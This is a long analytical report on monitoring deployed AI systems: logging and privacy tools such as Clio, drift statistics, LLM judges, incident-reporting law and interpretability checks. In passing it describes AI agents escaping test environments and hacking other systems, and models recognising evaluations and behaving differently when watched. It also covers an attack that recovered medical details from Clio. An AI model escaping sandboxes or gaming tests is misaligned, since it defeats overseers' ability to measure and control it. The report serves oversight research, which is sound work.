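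Most fields in this trace contain little private information, but the conversation itself can contain a lot. Full logs give investigators the best chance of reproducing a fault, but they also contain medical worries, business plans and unpublished code that thieves, courts and curious employees may want to see.

Strict access rules reduce that danger but make faults harder to find. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and that the company had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

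Recording the versions for every interaction, and keeping the text only of a random sample, conversations that a filter flags, and those that users report, is a better compromise than keeping only a random sample of the text. A random 1% of conversations is enough to estimate how often common faults occur, but it would leave out about 99% of the conversations that customers complain about.

Alternatively, software on the user's device can send only a summary of what happened. A code editor might report that users undid 8% of one version's edits and 12% of the next version's. This keeps the users' code private, but the developers have to decide what to count before they know what will go wrong, and the provider cannot rerun the original requests.

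The full record can also stay with the customer. During the complaints about Claude Code, one user audited 6,852 of their own session files, according to InfoQ. These files can show what an agent did on a customer's machine, but only the provider knows which filters and settings were active on its servers.

### Clio and what it leaves out

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study conversations without anyone reading them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model summarizes each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and counts.

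In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. Clio can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. It found a large group of accounts all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators banned the accounts after finding that they were working together.

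Clio is much less useful for tracing one complaint. It drops small clusters, so it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio can therefore support a safety investigation only when Anthropic removes some of its privacy protections. For these investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts.

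In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an AI evaluation organisation, design studies using the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, to compare the two. A provider could routinely make the same comparison by recording the model version with each conversation and checking whether a cluster of complaints grows after an update.

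Errors in such comparisons can be hard to notice. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the results depend on how researchers word their questions, and that nobody can check the answers against the conversations. The post's appendix (Anthropic, 2026) says that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even when there wasn't one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. A provider that changed its questions between two versions could mistake the effect of the wording for a regression.

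The privacy protection isn't guaranteed either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile against the real service. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data Anthropic was publishing, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

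Google's Urania system offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, described by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*. In its standard form, the guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in only one record. For any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The operator chooses ε and δ, which are both small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including a record can raise the probability of any result by only about 11%, so the results reveal very little about that record. *SHIP* (2026) explains that Urania achieves this partly by adding random noise to its counts of keywords and of conversations in each cluster. By November 2026, Google researchers were using Urania to study real prompts for making and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) points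 out that the protection doesn't depend on a model removing every private detail.

But a system that hides the effect of any one conversation can't reveal a fault that occurs in only one. Urania and Clio can show that a problem is becoming common, but handling a complaint requires detailed records, which have to come from another source.

### The cost of keeping and reading records

Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations avoid monitoring because it costs too much, but storing text is cheap. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, six months of full logs come to about 37 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing them costs about $730 a month. Agents that read many files produce much larger logs. At five megabytes a session, storing six months of logs for the same number of sessions would cost about $180,000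 a month.

Old checkpoints are also large. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving one checkpoint every five hours would use about 3,500 terabytes in a year, and storing them all would cost $70,000 a month by the end of that year. A company able to train such a model could afford this, and could reduce the bill by keeping only some of the older versions.

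Analysing conversations costs far more than storing them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024. Running it on all 10 million daily conversations would cost nearly $4,900 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. A provider with a limited budget should therefore store complete version records and analyse a sample of the conversations.

### Customers who forbid retention

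Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, which bar the provider from keeping their data. Anthropic excludes business customers from its published Clio results, and it excludes some organisations with zero-retention agreements even from its safety investigations. A provider may therefore know least about the customers who use its system for the most sensitive work.

The provider and the customer can divide the record between them. The provider keeps the interaction number, time, versions and filter decisions, while the customer keeps the conversation, the agent's actions and the outcome. If something goes wrong, the customer can choose to release that one conversation, and the interaction number links it to the provider's record. The provider could also keep a hash of the text to show later that the customer hadn't altered it. Making the hash with a secret key would prevent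 anyone else from testing guesses against it. Some privacy risk remains, and NIST AI 800-4 cites a warning that times and details of an agent's activity can help to identify its user.

This arrangement fails if the customer deletes its half too, and that can affect people other than the customer. In the CodeBot example, the people whose passwords were stolen had no say in what the shop kept. Where other people could suffer serious harm, deployers should have to keep the text for a minimum period, even if the provider never sees it.

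The EU's AI Act divides the duty similarly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a promotion. These systems must be able to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require otherwise. That minimum would be long enough to cover the three months between CodeBot's mistake and the shop's complaint, but too short for a security hole that someone finds a year later.

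The Act sets few requirements for what the logs must contain. It gives a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match, but the list doesn't include the system's version. An ordinary coding assistant usually wouldn't be high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

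### Spain's monitoring indicators

Spain has published more detailed advice, which AESIA (2025) says is based on a trial with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies. Its record-keeping guide suggests 19 fields, including the model's version and configuration, the inputs, the outputs and the identity of whoever logged the event. The fields cover most of the minimum record, but there are no separate ones for an agent's memory, system prompt or tools.

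A companion guide covers what to monitor. In it, AESIA (2025) defines an indicator as a measurement with a scale and a known meaning. For example, an insulin system might record a blood sugar level of 115 mg/dL. This becomes an indicator when the system also knows that the acceptable range is 70 to 99 and that a higher reading calls for a closer look at the patient. The guide lists examples in four groups:

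| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The AI system | Predictions per minute, response time, error rate, changes in the inputs |
| Infrastructure | Processor and memory use, time in operation, temperature |
| User actions | Logins, requests per user, time between interactions |
| Security | Failed logins, unauthorised changes to files, network traffic |

These indicators cover much of NIST's functionality, operations and security categories, but very little of human factors and none of large-scale impacts. They suit a system that makes one kind of prediction, which someone can later mark as right or wrong. With a chatbot, there is often no agreed correct answer to check its response against, and server temperature can be normal even when the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

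The listed indicators don't include the model's version, so an alert could show that errors had doubled without showing that they had doubled only for users of the newest checkpoint. The guide's example incident report includes the system's settings at the time of the fault, but a company can fill those in only if it was already recording them. Adding the manifest number to every measurement would solve this with almost no extra work.

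In June, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described the Spanish guides as non-binding recommendations until the EU approves common technical standards. Those standards could go further than the guides by requiring a version number in every log and a common format that both providers and deployers can read.

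## Detecting that behaviour has changed for the worse

Good records help a provider only once somebody suspects a fault, and a system's overall accuracy may not reveal one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a program to rank patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues recalculated its scores for about 5.5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened next (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, 2025). Of the patients in the riskiest tenth, 18.3% went into hospital or died in 2016, but only 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,300 more false alarms. Yet the program's accuracy, the share of all patients it classified correctly, was 89.87% in both years.

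Nobody had altered the program. It always flags a tenth of patients, however many are in danger, and it still caught about 48% of those who went into hospital or died. The share of patients who did so had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. Since 48% of 3.0% is 1.4% of all patients, only about 14% of the program's flags could be correct. The lower rate of hospital admission and death therefore explains nearly all of the decline in the share of correct flags.

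A hospital that watched only accuracy would have missed this. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar case, in which a model predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Over six simulated years, the model became slightly better at ranking patients by their chance of admission, but its average daily error in the number of beds, the measure a manager needs when staffing the wards, rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

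### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes earlier test results less accurate. It can come from the inputs, from the right answers or from the system itself, and each needs its own test. Suppose CodeBot starts to produce more insecure code:

| What changed | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More beginners are asking it for login pages | Compare recent requests with those from an earlier period |
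| The right answer | Researchers have found a hole in a library that used to be safe | Have experts mark recent cases, and run the unchanged reference version on them |
| The system | An update has made CodeBot less likely to encrypt passwords | Give the current and reference versions the same requests |

*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a teaching text, recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for detecting changes in a model's inputs. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's requests were under 100 words long and 55% of this year's are, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) used a score based on this test to tell one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of 500 patients, the score detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. But a change in inputs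 doesn't necessarily make a model perform worse, and the score can't show whether it has.

To detect a change in the right answer, the provider needs a reference version of the model that has stayed the same. If that version does worse on recent cases than on older cases of the same kind, the right answer has changed. The VA's figures suggest some such drift. The program's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and last years, while the actual rate fell by a fifth, so patients with the same predicted risk had become less likely to end up in hospital.

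*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change in the system itself: the share of test requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A difference may be an improvement, so someone has to inspect those requests. The measure also misses cases where both versions answer but the newer answer is worse, so the provider still has to score the content.

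*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June and in every trial when the test was repeated that August, although the checkpoint had not changed. One measure of its bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single summary score could have hidden the shift. Such shifts are another reason to test the service customers use, not just the checkpoint.

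### When the right answer comes late or never

The VA has to wait 90 days to learn whether a prediction was right. With the same wait, a company that releases a version every five hours would release 432 more before it knew the outcome, and until then it could only estimate how accurate its predictions were.

If a provider knows how accurate its system is on each type of request, it can estimate how a change in the mix of requests affects overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time on routine questions and 90% of the time on difficult ones. If difficult questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total, its expected accuracy falls from 98.1% to 96.3%. The provider can calculate this without marking any new answers, but the estimate will be wrong if the system has also become worse at either type.

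A more reliable method combines an automatic check of every answer with an expert check of a sample. Suppose an automatic grader approves 96% of all answers. Experts then mark 500 of them and approve 92%, while the grader approved 95% of the same 500. The grader's approval rate is about 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 93%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Some recorded outcomes are also misleading. If a nurse's visit keeps a flagged patient out of hospital, the VA records the warning as a false alarm. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses only the loans a bank does make, and tests whether the ones rated riskier are still the ones that default, regardless of how many default in total. A similar test would help the VA tell whether its program has become worse at ranking patients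 or fewer people fell ill that year.

Many chatbot answers never lead to an outcome that shows the provider whether they were right. When someone says they need attack code for an authorised security test, the provider usually can't find out whether that was true. It can only have people judge whether the answer followed its written policy, which can itself be wrong.

### How many cases a comparison needs

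The most direct way to find a change in the system is to run the same test suite on every version. Suppose CodeBot's reference version correctly refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a suite, and its provider wants to know whether a new version has slipped to 97%. Two samples will differ a little by chance. A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and aims for an 80% chance of an alarm when the fall is real (the power). Each version then needs about this many cases, by a more exact form of the rule for A/B tests that Xia and colleagues give:

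n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 0.98 and 0.97, n is about 3,800.

The provider can save work by giving both versions the same requests and looking only at those where the outcomes differ. If the outcomes differ for 2% of requests, about 1,600 requests are enough. The formula assumes that cases are independent, but test suites often contain several wordings of one question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that this repetition could triple the variance of a comparison, which would also triple the number of cases needed.

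Kaplan tested whether two small open models sought extra power, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. He first compared two runs of each unchanged model to see how much apparent drift was only noise. With 30 power-seeking questions in six wordings each, the smallest change he could reliably detect was, at best, about 3 percentage points. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A provider with a suite that small could report no significant change even after its model had begun refusing far fewer harmful requests, so it should always say how large a fall its test could have missed.

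The test settings matter as much as the number of questions. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its power-seeking score was indistinguishable from that of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. These were 8- and 9-billion-parameter models with deliberately bad training data, so the effect may differ in a large commercial system. But customers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a provider that tests only the default setting would miss a fault those customers see every day.

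An overall score can hide a fault in one area. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them clearly had. Scoring each behaviour separately solves this but requires more test cases, and each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Frequent releases and slow declines

A company that releases a version every five hours and compares each one with the last makes about 1,750 comparisons a year. At 5% significance, it should expect about 88 false alarms even if no version is ever worse than the one before. Half would be apparent improvements, which leaves almost one false report of a decline each week.

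The company could demand stronger evidence to keep the chance of even one false alarm in a year below 5%, but it would then need about 12,300 cases per version instead of 3,800. The test would detect a sudden fall of one point but could still miss a slow decline.

Suppose each release lowers the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. The company would need about 1.2 million cases per version to detect the first drop, from 98% to 97.95%. With 3,800 cases, comparing consecutive versions would raise an alarm 5.3% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. Almost every release would look acceptable. After 100 releases, about 21 days, the refusal rate would be down to 93%, and CodeBot would comply with harmful requests more than three times as often as before.

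A fixed reference version makes the decline visible:

| Releases since the reference version | Time | Refusal rate | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 97.95% | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 4 days | 97% | 3,800 |
| 40 | 8 days | 96% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 21 days | 93% | 270 |

The company detects nothing when it uses the 3,800 cases to compare each version with the last. If it compares versions further apart, the same cases give it an 80% chance of detecting the fall after four days and a more than 99% chance after eight.

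Afdideh and colleagues built a comparison with a fixed reference into a trial system for medical AI. One retrained version of a sepsis model detected 70.2% of cases. This was above the required minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the reference, so the system sent the version for clinical review. It approved the next version, which detected 69.7%, so other conditions in its rules must also have mattered. The researchers designed this run to test the rules, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

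Providers eventually have to replace the reference version, because customers want new abilities and correct answers change. But each time a provider adopts a new reference, it accepts any decline since the old one. It should therefore run a full set of safety tests before each replacement and keep the original version as a second comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which are limits on how far a model can move from the tested version before a new evaluation starts automatically. There is no agreed way yet to measure that distance for a general-purpose model.

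### Tests that allow repeated checking

Many monitoring systems check their results every time a new answer comes in. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because it requires the number of cases to be fixed in advance. Each additional check adds another chance for noise to cross the threshold. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied a common version of this practice to data streams in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

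Sequential tests solve the problem, and the simplest way to understand them is as a series of bets. Start with an imaginary stake of $1, and bet that CodeBot has become worse than its reference version, which wrongly answers 2% of harmful requests. Each time CodeBot wrongly answers one, multiply the stake by 1.5 (0.03 ÷ 0.02). Each time it correctly refuses, multiply by about 0.99 (0.97 ÷ 0.98). If the error rate is still 2%, the bet is fair:

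0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 1

The stake will then not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The provider can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm across all 1,750 releases combined. If the error rate rises to 3%, the stake reaches $20 after about 1,350 cases on average. These figures assume the provider has measured the reference version's error rate accurately.

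The method is slow to detect a fault after a system has worked well for a long time. After 10,000 cases at the normal error rate, the stake would typically be worth far less than a millionth of a dollar, and once a real fault began, it would take about 8,800 more cases just to bring the stake back to $1. *Which Loans, Not How Many* deals with this by restarting the test. Restarting removes the lifetime limit on false alarms, so the provider has to choose a threshold that makes them acceptably rare, say one every few years.

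A sequential test still needs to be run separately on each kind of request. When Li introduced a fault on one topic only, testing each topic separately detected it, but a test of the pooled scores never did.

### Who marks the answers

All these calculations depend on being able to tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. People are slow at this. At two minutes each, 3,800 answers would take one person 127 hours, so a company on a five-hour cycle would need about 25 people reading at all times. Most companies therefore use another language model to judge the answers and have people check a sample of its judgments.

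A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate of correct answers, θ, and the rate the judge reports, p:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose they are 95% and 90%. A true refusal rate of 98% then appears as 93.3%, and 97% as 92.45%. A fall of 1 point therefore appears as 0.85 points, and the judge's mistakes add noise, so the provider needs about 14,400 cases per version to detect the fall, instead of 3,800.

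If people have marked enough answers to measure q₁ and q₀, the provider can reverse the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

But the correction fails if the judge's error rates change from one version to the next. Suppose the new version phrases its refusals more clearly, and the judge now accepts 97% of the correct ones instead of 95%. The true refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 97%, but the rate measured by the judge rises from 93.3% to 94.4%. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. On biology questions, both judges he tried were much better at marking one model's answers than another's, and using the same correction for both models could make the better one appear worse with high statistical confidence.

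Kaplan is more optimistic, arguing that a judge's biases cancel out when it marks a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. In his experiments the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Fiedler's result concerns two unrelated models, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model should be much more alike, so reusing a correction for a few releases is reasonable. Over hundreds of releases, the model's style may drift along with its behaviour, so people need to mark a new sample.

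The judge can change too, since it is often another company's model. Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-mark some of a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Because the answers never change, a shift in the judge's marks must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge stricter instructions, which also made the product appear worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Without such a check, a company might withdraw a good update or wrongly attribute a real fault to the judge.

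### What users notice first

Users sometimes find a fault that the tests have missed. In one of Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of 2025, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

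Such a fault is hard to find because it barely changes the overall success rate. If a bug affects only 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 90% to 60%, overall success falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test on random requests would need about 250,000 cases per version to detect that. The same bug is obvious to a user whose requests keep going to the wrong server, which often happened here because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

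Anthropic's tests also missed one of the Claude Code faults of 2026. In April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, Anthropic told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt, and it says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems.

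Complaints are worth counting for each version, as a share of its users. Users rarely complain, though, when a system stops refusing requests it used to refuse, and news and rumours also affect how many people complain. A rise in complaints is a good reason to run more tests, but a provider shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

### When the tests stop measuring live behaviour

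A test suite becomes less useful if its questions get into the training data, as happened with Cursor's own benchmark. If a model keeps learning while in use, the provider also has to mark its test accounts and exclude their conversations from training.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. The permanent set allows comparison over time, while the fresh set shows whether the model has merely learned the old questions. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the provider should give them to the reference version as well. If the current version beats the reference on the old questions but not on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

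Repeated attempts can make a test unreliable even if its questions never leak. Suppose engineers keep making small changes and retesting, but never fix the fault. If each version has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%. A provider should count failed attempts as part of the evidence and hold back some questions for a final check.

A model may also recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a web research test, while the test was under way. Recognising a test can make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

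It is unclear how much this distorts the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding that adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" from a model's reasoning barely changes its answers, and evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model behave more safely even when its reasoning never mentions them. Searching the reasoning for such remarks therefore cannot rule out an effect. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but answers to the most test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others.

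The main danger for monitoring is that a system's ability to recognise tests may change between versions. If a new version is better at spotting tests, its score may rise while its behaviour towards customers gets worse. Providers can reduce this risk by building tests from real requests, with users' permission, and by checking whether bad answers in live use become less common as the test score rises. A growing mismatch between test scores and live results would be a warning even if nobody could explain it.

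### Looking inside the model

The Oxford initiative proposes monitoring the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Researchers would first identify the internal features involved in refusing harmful requests, then check after each update that those features were still present and working. The initiative calls this "differential interpretability". It expects checking, say, 50 features to be easier than sampling an enormous range of possible requests. It also expects that the check could run on every batch of updates and might reveal damage before the model's answers changed.

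Kaplan's experiments give some support to the third claim. He used published software to measure how far each model had moved along an internal direction associated with power-seeking. When three-quarters of the training data was harmful, the shift was 71% as large as with entirely harmful data, yet the model's answers with reasoning on still looked normal. An engineer with access to the weights would have had a warning that the standard test didn't give.

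But the reading also moved when the model's behaviour didn't get worse. Training on correct medical advice shifted it about twice as far as the harmful content then did. Two training runs on the same harmful data, with different random starting points, could differ by about 20% of the full shift on some traits. A provider that set an alarm on this reading alone would stop many harmless updates. To interpret the reading, the provider would need a comparison model trained on similar but harmless data, which is expensive to make for every release.

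A safety feature can also remain in a model but no longer work as intended, as in the small models that still represented requests as harmful but refused fewer of them. A monitor would therefore also have to check whether the feature still leads to refusals. The initiative accepts that current methods describe a fixed model and that tools for following these structures through training don't yet exist. For now, internal readings are useful as a reason to run more behavioural tests, but they can't replace those tests. Outside evaluators usually can't take internal readings because they have no access to the weights.

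Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that if every user had a separate model that kept learning, nobody could test each copy after each change. They suggest putting many copies through long simulated histories before release, pausing their learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a copy's behaviour will change. The prediction may fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, or if the simulations miss a dangerous state that copies reach in real use. Existing monitors could also go out of date as the model learns, because engineers set them up for the released version. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to limit how much a copy can learn before someone checks it, and to pause or reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer predict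 what it will do.

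## Reporting to an outside body, and what that body needs

A provider whose tests show that its model is getting worse can often keep the result to itself. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents to a public authority, but most of the reporting requirements depend on a death, an injury or some other serious harm. A fault can spread for months without causing serious harm that anyone traces to the model.

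### What companies have to report

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act place separate duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024), a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action.

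The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The authority in the country where it happened | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Binds nobody before December 2027 |
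| EU code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving a general-purpose model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The European Commission's AI Office | The same, for breaching the Act itself | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
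| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |

Articles 72 and 73 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules that define a high-risk system until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The two articles cover only high-risk systems, so they won't apply to anyone until those rules take effect.

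California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if this results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". A company must report before any harm occurs only if its model deceives it to get round the company's controls, the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York had planned its own definition, based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's.

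The fines also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million. An American company that expects a report to bring lawsuits or delay a product could decide that paying a $1 million fine is cheaper than reporting.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to CMS. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such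 tests. If they are right, a company could harm outsiders during a test without having to report it under the Act.

### A fault that nobody has to report

Suppose that over six months of updates, the share of CodeBot's login pages that store passwords unencrypted rises steadily from 2% to 8%. CodeBot writes 200,000 login pages a month, so the number of unsafe ones grows from 4,000 to 16,000 a month. Every week thieves rob a few of the small shops that use them. None of the shops knows about the other thefts or suspects CodeBot.

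No authority would learn of this through Article 73, even if that article already applied. A coding assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, and each theft is probably too small to count as serious harm to property. For a high-risk system, Article 72 would at least make the provider collect the data that show the trend. But the provider would keep the data, and the authority would see them only if it asked.

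Discrimination might be discovered sooner. An assistant that prices health insurance is high-risk, and it could breach fundamental-rights law if it gradually began to quote higher prices to one ethnic group. Such a breach is a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt, but the provider would still have to notice it before reporting it.

The code of practice uses much the same list of harms. Its signatories must also tell the AI Office when new evidence undermines their assessment of a model's systemic risks. Those risks are dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, so carelessly written login pages wouldn't count.

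California and New York would not receive a report either. Suppose that 60,000 shops eventually lose $20,000 each. The $1.2 billion total exceeds California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage, but the law counts only damage from a single incident. It also requires the model to have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

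Europe's data protection authorities would probably be the first officials to hear of the problem, because a business there normally has 72 hours to report a theft of personal data. Each shop would report its own losses, so nobody could connect the thefts unless the form asked which tool had written the code.

Something similar has already happened with a missing safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The public learned this from a risk report Anthropic published in August. A missing filter injures nobody by itself, and no trigger in the table clearly covers one.

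Periodic reports like those in the UN's rules for automated cars could reveal both faults. Every quarter, a provider could report how often its current version and a fixed reference version show each of a few harmful behaviours, how many cases it tested, and how small a change the test could detect. It could also list any safeguard that had been off and for how long. If the rules required an immediate report whenever a rate doubled, CodeBot's provider would have to file one after about two months, when the share of unsafe pages reached 4%. The authority should choose some of the behaviours, because a provider that chose them all could leave out the one that was getting worse.

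### What incident databases can and can't show

Several public databases collect AI failures, whether or not the law requires a report. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports and counts only events that led to harm, so the same event can appear in one and not the other. Sidhu and colleagues found similar inconsistencies at every stage, from what counts as an incident to what a report contains. They also note that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this.

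Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether companies follow the rules after release. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records, leaving out scams, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. They then used software to search the reports and other data for signs that the company had met each of nine legal or voluntary standards.

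In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and it classified these cases as non-compliant. Companies had complied at least partly in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that journalists, users or other outsiders detected. The study concludes that internal monitoring may be the most valuable improvement a company can make.

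The figures don't support the word "non-compliant". Article 72 didn't bind anyone when these incidents happened, although it is fair to ask whether companies were already doing what it would require. It also covers only high-risk systems, while the percentages are shares of all 480 incidents.

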